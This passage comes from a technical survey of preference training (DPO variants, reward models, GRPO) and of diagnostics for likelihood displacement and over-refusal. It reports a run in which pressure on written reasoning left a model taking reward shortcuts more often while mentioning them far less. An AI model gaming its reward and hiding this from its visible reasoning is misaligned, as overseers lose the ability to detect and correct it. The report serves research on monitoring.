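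Masking also has limits. The paracetamol pair differs only in the words "Do not" and "You can safely". A model trained on those words alone might learn to begin the sentence with "Do" without learning much about combining medicines. Training on the whole sentence would provide more context but would also put some downward pressure on the shared words. Even with masking, an update based on the differing words can change the probability of the shared words, because the network uses the same parameters for every word.

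Lai and colleagues ran the closest test on edited pairs, using a token-weighted loss for therapy replies. The results support the idea, but the replies were too short to show that it holds for long answers that differ in one sentence.

Segment-level losses make a coarser division, such as the one between reasoning and final answer in *Beyond Safe Answers*. The model writes five responses to a harmful prompt, and a judge scores the safety of both segments in each. For each kind of segment *s*, the loss compares two distributions over the five responses:

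$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_s(i) \log q_s(i)$$

Here *p_s* gives more weight to safer segments. The distribution *q_s* gives more weight to segments whose average log-probability per token has increased most since training began.

Separate scores greatly reduced unsafe reasoning. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, 6.7 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning was unsafe with the full method, compared with 40.3 per cent without the loss on reasoning segments. The five responses were separate samples, not minimal edits, so the experiment supports penalising the specific part of a response that is unsafe but does not test edited pairs.

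The segment loss can also miss displacement, because *q_s* does not change if the average log-probability of all five segments falls by the same amount. Another term protects useful answers by penalizing changes in the model's next-token probabilities along responses to benign prompts. The model complied with 95.6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts before training, 74.4 per cent after training with this term, and 37.2 per cent after training without it.

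### A different penalty for moving away from the reference model

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty from which the DPO loss follows. Let *t* be a response's current probability divided by its reference probability. The usual penalty uses the function *t* log *t*, which is lowest at *t* = 1/e, which gives their bound of 37 per cent. They prove that a function must have its lowest point at 1 or above to rule out this kind of fall, but not that this is enough to prevent displacement in training.

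The function must also become infinitely steep as *t* approaches zero, which guarantees that the best solution gives every response some probability and lets the derivation of a DPO-like loss go through. The function ½(log *t*)² meets both conditions although it is not convex, that is, it does not curve upward everywhere. It gives the SquaredPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t^+}{t^+} - \beta\,\frac{\log t^-}{t^-}\right)$$

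Dividing by *t* makes the loss more sensitive to a completion that has lost probability. If the chosen completion has fallen to half its reference probability, its term is twice as large as in DPO.

Differentiating the loss shows that the rejected completion's weight also grows as its probability falls. If *t⁺* is 0.5 and *t⁻* is 0.1, the rejected completion has almost ten times the weight of the chosen one, which works against staying in the disentanglement band. Much of the protection probably comes from the push stopping early. With β = 0.01, the push has almost vanished once the rejected completion falls to one two-hundredth of its reference probability, whereas DPO's push would hardly have weakened by then.

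The term for the chosen completion also peaks at *t* = e, so the loss stops pushing the completion up once it is about 2.7 times as likely as before. This works well for a sound answer that the model already gives but badly for a rare refusal, since a refusal with a probability of 0.001 would get no direct push beyond 0.0027. If an unsafe completion rises past the same ratio, the loss pushes it further up.

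Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs. A GPT-4 judge compared its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen completions still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Of the completions that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. SquaredPO clearly prevented the sustained decline seen with DPO. But its win rate stayed close to the 50 per cent expected if training had changed nothing, so the run is better evidence of stability than of learning. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

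### The two parts of Suan

*Suan* sets aside the derivation from a reward problem and designs the gradients directly. Its loss adds a penalty on movement to a preference term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma(m + \tau) + \beta\left[\log \cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log t^+\right) + \log \cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log t^-\right)\right]$$

Here *m* is the margin, τ is a constant, and *t⁺* and *t⁻* are the same probability ratios as in SquaredPO. The preference term uses the actual margin, not its change since training began, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly gets little further training. The second term grows when the probability of either completion rises above or falls below its reference value. Its influence on training is bounded, so it cannot overwhelm the preference term on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

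In the arithmetic example from the start, the probability of the chosen completion has fallen from 0.50 to 0.20 and that of the rejected, unsafe completion from 0.40 to 0.02. With β = 0.1, DPO still pushes the chosen completion up and the rejected one down, each with a weight of 0.045. With τ = 1 and the same β, Suan's preference term has a weight of 0.036, and the penalty adds an upward push of 0.021 on the chosen completion and 0.045 on the rejected one. The net push is upward for both, 0.057 on the chosen completion and 0.010 on the rejected one, so training no longer directly lowers the probability of the unsafe completion. This limits the damage, but it also limits how unlikely the unsafe completion can become.

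The experiments covered eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each pretrained model first received supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, then preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. The table averages the published results over the eight models. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe response, averaged over four test sets.

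| Training | Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest | Refusals of harmless prompts, OR-Bench | Helpfulness on AlpacaEval (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer but also made them refuse many more harmless requests and give less helpful answers. Some of SafeDPO's low attack success rates come from models whose output had degraded so badly that the safety score means little. Suan kept refusals of harmless prompts low but was less safe than DPO, with an attack success rate that was higher in 31 of 32 comparisons and almost twice as high on average. Its clearest advantage is over IPO, because it refused about as many harmless prompts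 as IPO but complied with fewer than half as many harmful ones.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards Suan, because its settings were tuned on three of the same benchmarks, while the other losses used the default settings from their own publications. A separate test on Llama-3.1 varied β for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan remained more helpful and less prone to over-refusal than the other two. The test did not vary the learning rate, which may matter as much, since large update steps are one plausible reason for the lost refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

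*Suan* attributes its low over-refusal to keeping the model close to the reference. Chosen completions lost much of their likelihood with DPO and SafeDPO but not with Suan, though the published curves cover only Gemma-2. Gemma-2 also had the lowest over-refusal of the models after DPO, at 13.6 per cent on XSTest and 11.1 per cent on OR-Bench. The results therefore show that displacement and over-refusal occur under the same losses, but not that models with more displacement refuse more.

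### When a higher chosen probability helps

Protecting the chosen completion is worthwhile only if that completion is at least as good as what the model would otherwise write. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this most directly, training one model with APO-zero and APO-down on datasets whose chosen answers came from different sources. If this is right, APO-zero should do better when the chosen answers are better than the model's own, and APO-down should do better when they are worse. The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, in percentage points, averaged over all 18 checkpoints.

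| Source of the chosen answers | APO-zero, June | APO-down, June | APO-zero, August | APO-down, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weaker models (off-policy) | −2.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +3.5 |
| The model itself (on-policy) | 0.0 | +1.6 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| The model, revised by GPT-4-turbo (CLAIR) | +2.9 | −5.2 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo (Stronger Preferred) | −2.7 | −12.5 | −12.0 | +0.2 |

The off-policy and CLAIR results agree with the prediction on both versions of the benchmark. The on-policy results are less clear. APO-zero had the best single checkpoint, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count in its favour, but APO-down did better on average. For answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, the ranking of the two losses reversed between the June and August versions, and supervised fine-tuning beat both. Quality relative to the model matters, but it is not enough to determine which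 loss to use when the two completions also differ in many irrelevant ways.

Supervised fine-tuning gives a simpler check, since it only raises the probability of the chosen answers. After training on answers from mostly weaker models, the best checkpoint scored 1.95 points below the starting model in June and 2.85 above it in August. With GPT-4-turbo's answers, the best gains were 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August. Better answers helped more, although the weaker ones were not always harmful.

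Safety datasets often mix these cases. The chosen completions may include sound warnings, curt refusals worse than the model's usual help, and harmful answers that a judge ranked above more harmful ones. A single loss will be wrong for some of these pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the anchored loss separately for each pair, using a reward model to score the pairs before training.

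The choice of loss also depends on how the developer made the pair. When the developer inserts careless advice into the model's own sound answer, the chosen completion is already what the model tends to write, so training only has to preserve its probability. A one-sided term such as DPOP's is enough for that. When the developer instead repairs a dangerous answer that the model often gives, the safe version may start out unlikely, and training then has to raise its probability. A loss that mainly holds completions near the reference model would not raise it enough.

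## Reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the pairs only to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's own answers, and the language model learns from those scores. Training therefore no longer acts directly on the probabilities of the two completions in a pair. But a reward model trained on pairs can make a related mistake, and some reinforcement learning methods can lower the probability of good answers much as DPO does.

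### Scores in place of probabilities

A reward model *r* gives every response a score. Its usual loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right)$$

As Yuan and colleagues note, this loss also depends only on a margin. Both scores can fall while the loss decreases, and the formulas for a single DPO step also apply if the gradients of the scores replace those of the log-probabilities. The consequences are milder because scores do not have to add up to one, so lowering both scores does not automatically raise the score of any other response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that comparisons supervise only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. If the rewards for all answers to a prompt fell by the same amount, reinforcement learning would still favour the same answers.

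A fall confined to the pair is more dangerous. Suppose training on the paracetamol pair changes the scores as follows.

| Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Sound warning (chosen) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Careless advice (rejected) | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Careless advice in other words | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss on the pair has fallen from 0.60 to 0.11, but the reworded careless advice now has the highest score, so reinforcement learning would train the language model to give it. A developer is more likely to catch this than under DPO, which never samples a third response. In reinforcement learning, the language model has to produce the reworded advice before it can be rewarded for it, so the advice appears among the sampled answers, where a person can find it and add it to the data as a rejected completion.

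### Teaching a reward model to notice small differences

Many reward models compute the score as the inner product of a weight vector with the hidden embedding of the whole response. If only the weight vector changes, one training step widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to

$$\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert^2$$

where *h⁺* and *h⁻* are the two embeddings. Whatever the completions share, such as length and tone, cancels out. A minimal pair therefore teaches the reward model little except the difference that matters. But if the embeddings are nearly identical it also teaches slowly, until training changes the embeddings themselves.

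A reward model trained on loosely matched pairs can learn the same shortcuts as DPO. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that the model may learn to favour longer or more polite responses. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, obviously bad rejected responses may teach only coarse preferences, while very similar pairs can make labels noisy and expensive. The risk from similar pairs is smaller when a developer creates the pair by inserting a known error, since the developer then knows the right label without asking a rater.

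Reward models have trouble with small differences. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on RewardBench, a general benchmark, and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge responds to content rather than style. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent; guessing would score 50.

| Judge | RewardBench, chat | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 67.2 | 91.7 |
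| ArmoRM (8B) | 96.9 | 67.8 | 92.4 |
| JudgeLRM (8B) | 96.6 | 54.2 | 91.3 |
| RubricARM (8B) | 90.8 | 69.8 | 62.3 |
| RightDiff (8B) | 89.4 | 73.1 | 92.4 |

JudgeLRM is nearly perfect on ordinary chat comparisons and near chance on the harder ones. RightDiff must list the differences between two responses and mark each as material or immaterial before giving a verdict. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward only for a correct verdict, scaled by how well its list matched reference evidence. It did best on the harder chat comparisons but gained almost nothing on safety, where several judges already scored above 90. The proprietary judges in the comparison date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

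Chen and colleagues trained RightDiff on about 55,000 examples from existing preference datasets, not on minimal pairs. Their results show that a model can be taught to attend to the right difference, but not whether one-sentence edits would teach this as well. A category average for safety also does not show whether a judge would notice one dangerous sentence in an otherwise sound answer.

### Group-relative policy optimization

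Even with accurate scores, the language model still has to learn from them. Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward of answer *i*, *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *A_i* is the answer's advantage. Training pushes the probability of every token in an answer up if the answer's advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

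If seven of eight answers earn a reward of 1 for being correct and the eighth earns 0, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. As the model improves, GRPO pushes down each remaining failure more strongly.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. With a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, a group of refusals would then cause no update, unlike the pairs of refusals in Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment. With a graded reward, the group would cause an update whenever the refusals' scores differ. If four refusals score 0.90 and four score 0.91, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. GRPO would then lower the probability of four acceptable refusals because of a trivial difference in reward.

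### A good answer beside a nearly good one

With right-or-wrong rewards and small steps, the formulas for DPO extend to a whole group. A good answer with gradient *g_i* changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i \mid x) \approx C\left(\underset{\text{good } j}{\text{mean}}\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle - \underset{\text{bad } k}{\text{mean}}\,\langle g_i, g_k\rangle\right)$$

where *C* is positive and the first average includes the answer itself. The good answer loses probability if its gradient overlaps more, on average, with those of the bad answers than with those of the good ones. With one answer of each kind, this is the DPO formula.

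Suppose the gradients of seven correct solutions each have a squared norm of 4 and an inner product of 3 with one another. A wrong solution shares most of their steps but has a larger gradient, and its inner product with each of them is 5. The first average is (4 + 6 × 3)/7, or about 3.1. Because this is less than the wrong solution's 5, all seven correct solutions lose probability, each changing by −1.9*C*.

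GRPO has a safeguard against suppressing good answers along with bad ones, which DPO lacks. Averaged over all possible groups of samples, a small GRPO step on a single question raises the total probability of good answers, provided the samples come from the current model. Because the total probabilities of good and bad answers add up to one, the average gradient of good answers points towards a higher total for good answers, and the average gradient of bad answers points the opposite way. But a single group of eight may be unrepresentative. The guarantee also covers only the total, so some kinds of good answer can still lose probability to others.

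### Experiments on negative updates

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether GRPO lowers the probability of correct solutions in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and Deng and colleagues kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each of these problems, they applied a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct solutions, and then reset the model.

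For the DeepSeek model, correct solutions lost probability on a substantial share of the problems. For the two Qwen models, many correct solutions gained only a little probability. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement", which is broader than likelihood displacement because it includes small gains. When they repeated the update without penalizing wrong solutions, many of the smallest gains became several times larger. The smallest gains tended to occur on problems where a wrong solution was nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format.

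Dropping the negative updates altogether is not a clear improvement. In full training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, doing so lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. About half of that loss comes from a single question on AIME24, a 30-question competition, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Deng and colleagues instead remove the penalty only from selected tokens. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, derives the selection from the influence of one token on another:

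$$\alpha = \left\langle e_y - \pi,\; e_{y'} - \pi' \right\rangle \, \left\langle h, h' \right\rangle$$

The token *y* belongs to a correct solution and *y′* to a wrong one. Each *e* is a list with a 1 for the token that appears and 0 for every other token, each π is the list of the model's predicted probabilities at that position, and each *h* is the hidden embedding there. The first factor compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions, and the second compares the contexts. If α is positive, lowering the probability of the token in the wrong solution also lowers the probability of the token in the correct one.

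According to the formula, shared text is most at risk where the model gives it a low probability. If only two tokens are possible and both solutions contain the same one, the first factor is 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *p′*), where *p* and *p′* are its probabilities in the two solutions. This is 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.005 when both are 0.95, so the less probable token has a hundred times the influence if the contexts are equally similar. The formula covers only the output layer, so the influence in the full network may differ.

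In one of Ren's examples, the problem is to count the odd primes below 30, and the correct answer is nine. A wrong solution lists all the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight. GRPO penalizes the whole solution for this one omission. The tokens with high influence include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which all belong in a correct solution. The correct and wrong solutions amount to a loosely matched minimal pair that the model generated itself.

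A problem's average influence score also helps predict whether its gains will be small. For the DeepSeek model, half of the ten problems with the highest scores were among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with 17.5 per cent for a random ranking. Removing the penalty from high-influence tokens increased the gains in the one-step test, while removing it from the same number of random tokens increased them only modestly. The table shows average scores on the five benchmarks after full training.

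| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with selected tokens spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

All five averages improved, but they weight every benchmark equally, and some benchmarks are very small. The largest gain, for the 3-billion-parameter model, comes mostly from one more correct answer on AIME24 and five more on the 40-question AMC set. The same model did worse on two of the larger benchmarks.

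The one-step results also have a weakness. Ren describes a test on 40 problems that used an enlarged learning rate to make the trends visible, but a large step can lower the probability of a model's earlier answers regardless of the training data. Comparisons between methods at the same learning rate are therefore more reliable than the absolute drops in probability. Ren also cautions that higher confidence in particular correct answers does not necessarily mean better reasoning or alignment.

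A later analysis, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), extends the theory to models that call a search tool. It identifies two kinds of wrong answers that make correct answers lose probability: those whose internal representations resemble those of correct answers, and those to which the model assigned low probability. Both kinds also matter in DPO, although very unlikely answers are rarer when answers are sampled from the model.

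At each checkpoint throughout training, Wang and colleagues measured whether the positive and negative parts of the update moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of the run. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with PPO on general preference prompts, and Gemma4-E4B with GRPO on calling software functions. In all three runs, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative part largely cancelled this movement. The negative part did not consistently steer the model towards any particular replacement, contrary to what the squeezing effect might suggest. Wang and colleagues think it keeps the model exploring alternatives. Versions of PPO and GRPO that adjusted the strength of the negative part during training scored higher than the standard methods, including on mathematics and customer-service tasks. Some of these versions strengthened the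 negative part, so weaker penalties are not always better.

### From mathematics to safety

None of these experiments on negative updates concerns safety. OpenAI's safe-completion training and Kim and Kumar's training with competing rewards both used reinforcement learning for safety, but their results concern the finished models' answers and do not show whether negative updates suppressed good answers.

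The group formula suggests how that could happen. Suppose a model answers the question about bleach with five refusals, two helpful safe answers and one answer with unsafe detail, and any safe answer earns a reward of 1. The refusals and the helpful answers then have equal advantages. Suppose also that each of these seven answers has a squared norm of 4, an inner product of 3 with each other answer of its own kind, and an inner product of 0 with each answer of the other kind. The unsafe answer shares much of its text with the helpful ones, so its inner product is 2.5 with each of them and 0 with each refusal. Each refusal then changes by +2.3*C* and each helpful answer by −1.5*C*. Total safety improves, as expected from the safeguard, but the model becomes more likely to refuse.

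A reward that also scores helpfulness would counteract this shift. If the helpful answers scored 0.9, the refusals 0.1 and the unsafe answer 0, the refusals would fall below the group's average of 0.29, and GRPO would make them less likely. Not penalizing the text that the unsafe answer shares with the helpful ones might also help, but nobody has tested the token-level method on safety data.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

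Training can also change how a model describes its behaviour without removing that behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The analysis looked at shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

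Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with signs of a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. This mechanism differs from likelihood displacement because it does not depend on text shared between good and bad answers. The practical risk is similar to that of training against one wording of careless advice, in that one form of the behaviour becomes rarer while the behaviour continues in another.

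## Diagnostics before, during and after training

A developer has to measure separately which responses have gained probability, because neither a falling preference loss nor a rising reward shows this. The developer can start measuring before the first training step.

### Scoring pairs with CHES

The CHES score of Razin and colleagues uses only the starting model to estimate which pairs will make their chosen completions less likely. Add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen completion, and call the sum *H⁺*. Do the same for the rejected completion to get *H⁻*. Then

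$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means more similar completions and a greater expected loss. Suppose *H⁺* is (2, 1), with a squared norm of 5. If *H⁻* is (3, 2), the inner product is 8 and the score is 8 − 5 = 3. If *H⁻* is (1, −1), the inner product is 1 and the score is 1 − 5 = −4, so the second pair should be less risky.

The length-normalized form replaces the sums with averages. With *n⁺* and *n⁻* for the numbers of tokens, it is

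$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \frac{\langle H^+, H^-\rangle}{n^+ n^-} - \frac{\lVert H^+\rVert^2}{(n^+)^2}$$

If the chosen completion and the second rejected completion each have two tokens, and the first rejected completion has four, the normalized scores are −0.25 and −1. The order is the same, but the gap is much smaller.

Razin and colleagues tested the unnormalized score in the same way as edit distance, by training with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. They used UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another general preference dataset. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of chosen completions always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose somewhat in the lowest-scoring groups. AlpacaFarm gave similar results. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two final embeddings predicted the drops. This is good evidence that the score can rank groups of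 ordinary pairs, but it does not show how well the score predicts the change for a single pair.

Length may account for part of this success, since the rejected completion was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. More than 99 per cent of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so each extra rejected token tends to raise the score. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a chosen completion of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100², or 5,000, regardless of their content, while their normalized score would be zero. A longer rejected completion also tends to have a larger gradient, which can itself lower both probabilities. The comparison did not include a ranking by length alone.

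The score also depends on the simplifying assumptions of the theory behind it, such as treating hidden embeddings as directly trainable. It reflects only the immediate effect of training on one pair and sets all the theory's coefficients to 1.

The score also fails to distinguish some minimal pairs. The model predicts the first differing word from the same embedding in both completions, so a pair that differs only in its last token scores exactly zero. "No" over "Never" and "Yes" over "No" both score zero, although training on them moved probability to very different answers. For the paracetamol pair, both forms of the score should be close to zero. That is probably unremarkable on the unnormalized scale, where differences in length produce large positive and negative values. On the normalized scale it is near the top, because two average embeddings of equal norm cannot score above zero.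 The two forms could therefore lead to different decisions about whether to discard the pair.

CHES filtering did not improve general instruction following in an independent test. Pang and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback by CHES score, trained Llama-3-8B on the remaining pairs, and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions. The model won 13.9 per cent of comparisons when they kept 90 per cent of the pairs and 11.9 per cent when they kept half, compared with 16.8 per cent for plain DPO. The plain DPO model came from another team, so differences in training may have contributed to the gap. Scoring the dataset took about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, while training on it took 40.

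Quality ratings take no extra work if the dataset already includes them, but they are a poor substitute for measuring similarity. Pang and colleagues found that when two completions had a larger rating gap, a separate embedding model tended to place them closer together. For minimal safety data, CHES is best used to choose which pairs a person reads first. The reader can then discard a pair of equally good refusals and keep a pair that differs by one dangerous sentence.

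### Separate curves for chosen and rejected completions

During training, the developer should plot the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, alongside the margin. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH for 1,000 epochs.

| Epoch | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
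|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

On the training pairs, the margin grew elevenfold while the log-probability of the chosen completions fell by 61.1, even though the model had trained on them a thousand times. Curves for held-out pairs, which Yuan and colleagues plotted in their summarization experiments, are more useful because they show whether the change extends to new prompts. The developer should also record the share of pairs whose chosen completion has become less likely, since a few large gains can hide many losses in an average.

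| Chosen | Rejected | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The intended result |
| Stays level | Falls | Good if the model already gave the chosen answer often |
| Falls | Falls further | Other responses have gained, and only samples can show whether they are safe |
| Rises | Rises less | The unsafe completion has become more likely |

Preference accuracy can hide the last two patterns. The DPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes an "implicit reward" for each completion, β times the change in its log-probability since training began, and counts a pair as correct if the chosen completion has the higher reward. In the first worked example, both completions lost probability, but the pair counts as correct because the chosen completion's reward is −0.092 and the rejected one's is −0.300. A pair also counts as correct if the chosen completion's probability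 stays at 0.10 while the unsafe one's falls from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the model is still five times as likely to give the unsafe answer.

Mouiche and Bahi track a fixed set of variants of each completion, including paraphrases and versions in a different format, to find where lost probability has gone. For the paracetamol pair, the set should include rewordings of both the warning and the careless advice. Plotting a separate curve for each would show whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic.

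Another control would help when the completions came from the model itself, because almost any large update makes a model's earlier samples less likely. The developer can hold some of the starting model's responses to the same prompts out of training. If their likelihood falls as much as that of the chosen completions, the pairs may have little to do with the drop. This control is a proposal, and no published run appears to have used it.

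### The shared opening, the differing sentence and the shared ending

In a minimal pair, a developer can also see which part of the text lost probability. After aligning the two completions once, the developer can sum the token log-probabilities within each region, and these sums add up to the total for the whole completion. The invented figures below show what training might do to the paracetamol pair.

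| Region | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Differing sentence | +0.5 | −6.0 | +6.5 |
| Shared ending | −4.0 | −5.5 | +1.5 |
| Whole completion | −6.5 | −14.5 | +8.0 |

The chosen completion's log-probability has fallen by 6.5 overall, but the warning has become more likely in its context, so a model that has written the opening will still tend to give the warning. The opening's drop of 3.0 needs attention because the model now begins its answer this way only a twentieth as often. It may have switched to an equally good opening or begun to refuse the question, and the margin doesn't show either change.

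A drop in the ending's probability matters less if it affects only "Rest and plenty to drink will also help" than if it affects an explanation of the danger. The worst pattern is a drop in the probability of the differing sentence in both completions, because the model is then following the same opening with some third kind of advice.

The developer can examine that third kind directly. At the first differing word, the model assigns a probability to every token, so a list of the most likely tokens shows how much probability has moved from "Do" and "You" to alternatives such as "It". The developer can then sample a few dozen continuations from the end of the shared opening to see how often the model gives the warning, careless advice or neither. The samples can include wordings that nobody thought to put in a prepared list of paraphrases.

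These regional checks are also proposals. They follow from Yuan and colleagues' one-word analysis, and the word-by-word gradients in their GPT-2 experiment fit the expected pattern. However, no study appears to have tested whether a fall in a particular region predicts unsafe answers.

### Gradient norms and inner products

Gradients can help explain why a curve is falling. For a few dozen held-out pairs, the developer computes the gradient of each completion's log-probability at the start of training and at several checkpoints. The developer then compares the two gradients' inner product with their squared norms to see whether a DPO step on that pair should raise the chosen completion's log-probability and lower the rejected one's, lower both, or raise both. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected completion's gradient is often the larger one in practice.

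If the comparison predicts that the chosen completion's probability will rise but it falls, as in the GPT-2 runs with shared suffixes, the developer should look for another cause, such as the effect of other pairs or large update steps. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that those runs did not violate their condition and suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

Chen, Wu and colleagues plotted the ratio of the two completions' weights beside the probability curves for models of up to 7 billion parameters. When the ratio stayed well inside the disentanglement band, the chosen completion tended to hold its probability while the rejected one fell, which supports using the band as a check during training.

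Gradients predict individual changes less reliably. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used them to predict how one training step on harmful prompts would change a model's preference for refusing each of 200 harmless prompts. They then took the step and measured the actual changes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37 across three models. A developer can avoid the approximation by taking one real step on a copy of the model, with the usual optimizer and batch, and measuring the log-probabilities before and after.

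*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* also checks the dataset as a whole by averaging the gradients of all the rejected completions. For random samples from the reference model, the expected average is zero. If the average is well above sampling noise, the rejected completions differ systematically from what the model would write, so training against them pushes the model in a consistent direction. The developer would still have to find out whether that direction is the intended one.

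### The refusal preference margin

Chen, Hao and colleagues also measure the balance between refusing and helping on harmless prompts that look dangerous. For a prompt *x* with a prepared refusal and a prepared helpful answer, the refusal preference margin is

$$m_{\text{refusal}} = \log \pi(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x) - \log \pi(y_{\text{help}} \mid x)$$

A positive margin means that the model assigns the refusal the higher probability. The margin was measured before and after supervised safety training, and again with a method that removes the part of such prompts' gradients that overlaps with the main directions of harmful-prompt gradients. The table lists the margin and the share of harmless prompts that each model answered.

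| Model and training | Refusal preference margin | XSTest answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, before | 0.187 | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-7B, supervised | −0.086 | 80.9% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-7B, gradients adjusted | −0.141 | 89.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 0.215 | 80.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, supervised | −0.093 | 89.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, gradients adjusted | −0.118 | 92.0% | 72.0% |

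On XSTest, the models answered more prompts as the margin fell. But after supervised training, Gemma answered fewer prompts on OR-Bench-Hard, although its margin had dropped below zero. Before training, the two models had similar margins but answered very different proportions of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. The margin can help compare checkpoints of one model, but it cannot replace sampling.

Like any margin, this measure can also hide a fall in both log-probabilities, so the developer should plot the two separately here as well. Response length also affects it, because a long helpful answer normally has a much lower total log-probability than a one-line refusal. The published values are so close to zero that they may be averages per token, although the formula uses whole responses. The models in this study were not trained with DPO, so the measure is untested as a sign of displacement.

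### Sorting fresh responses

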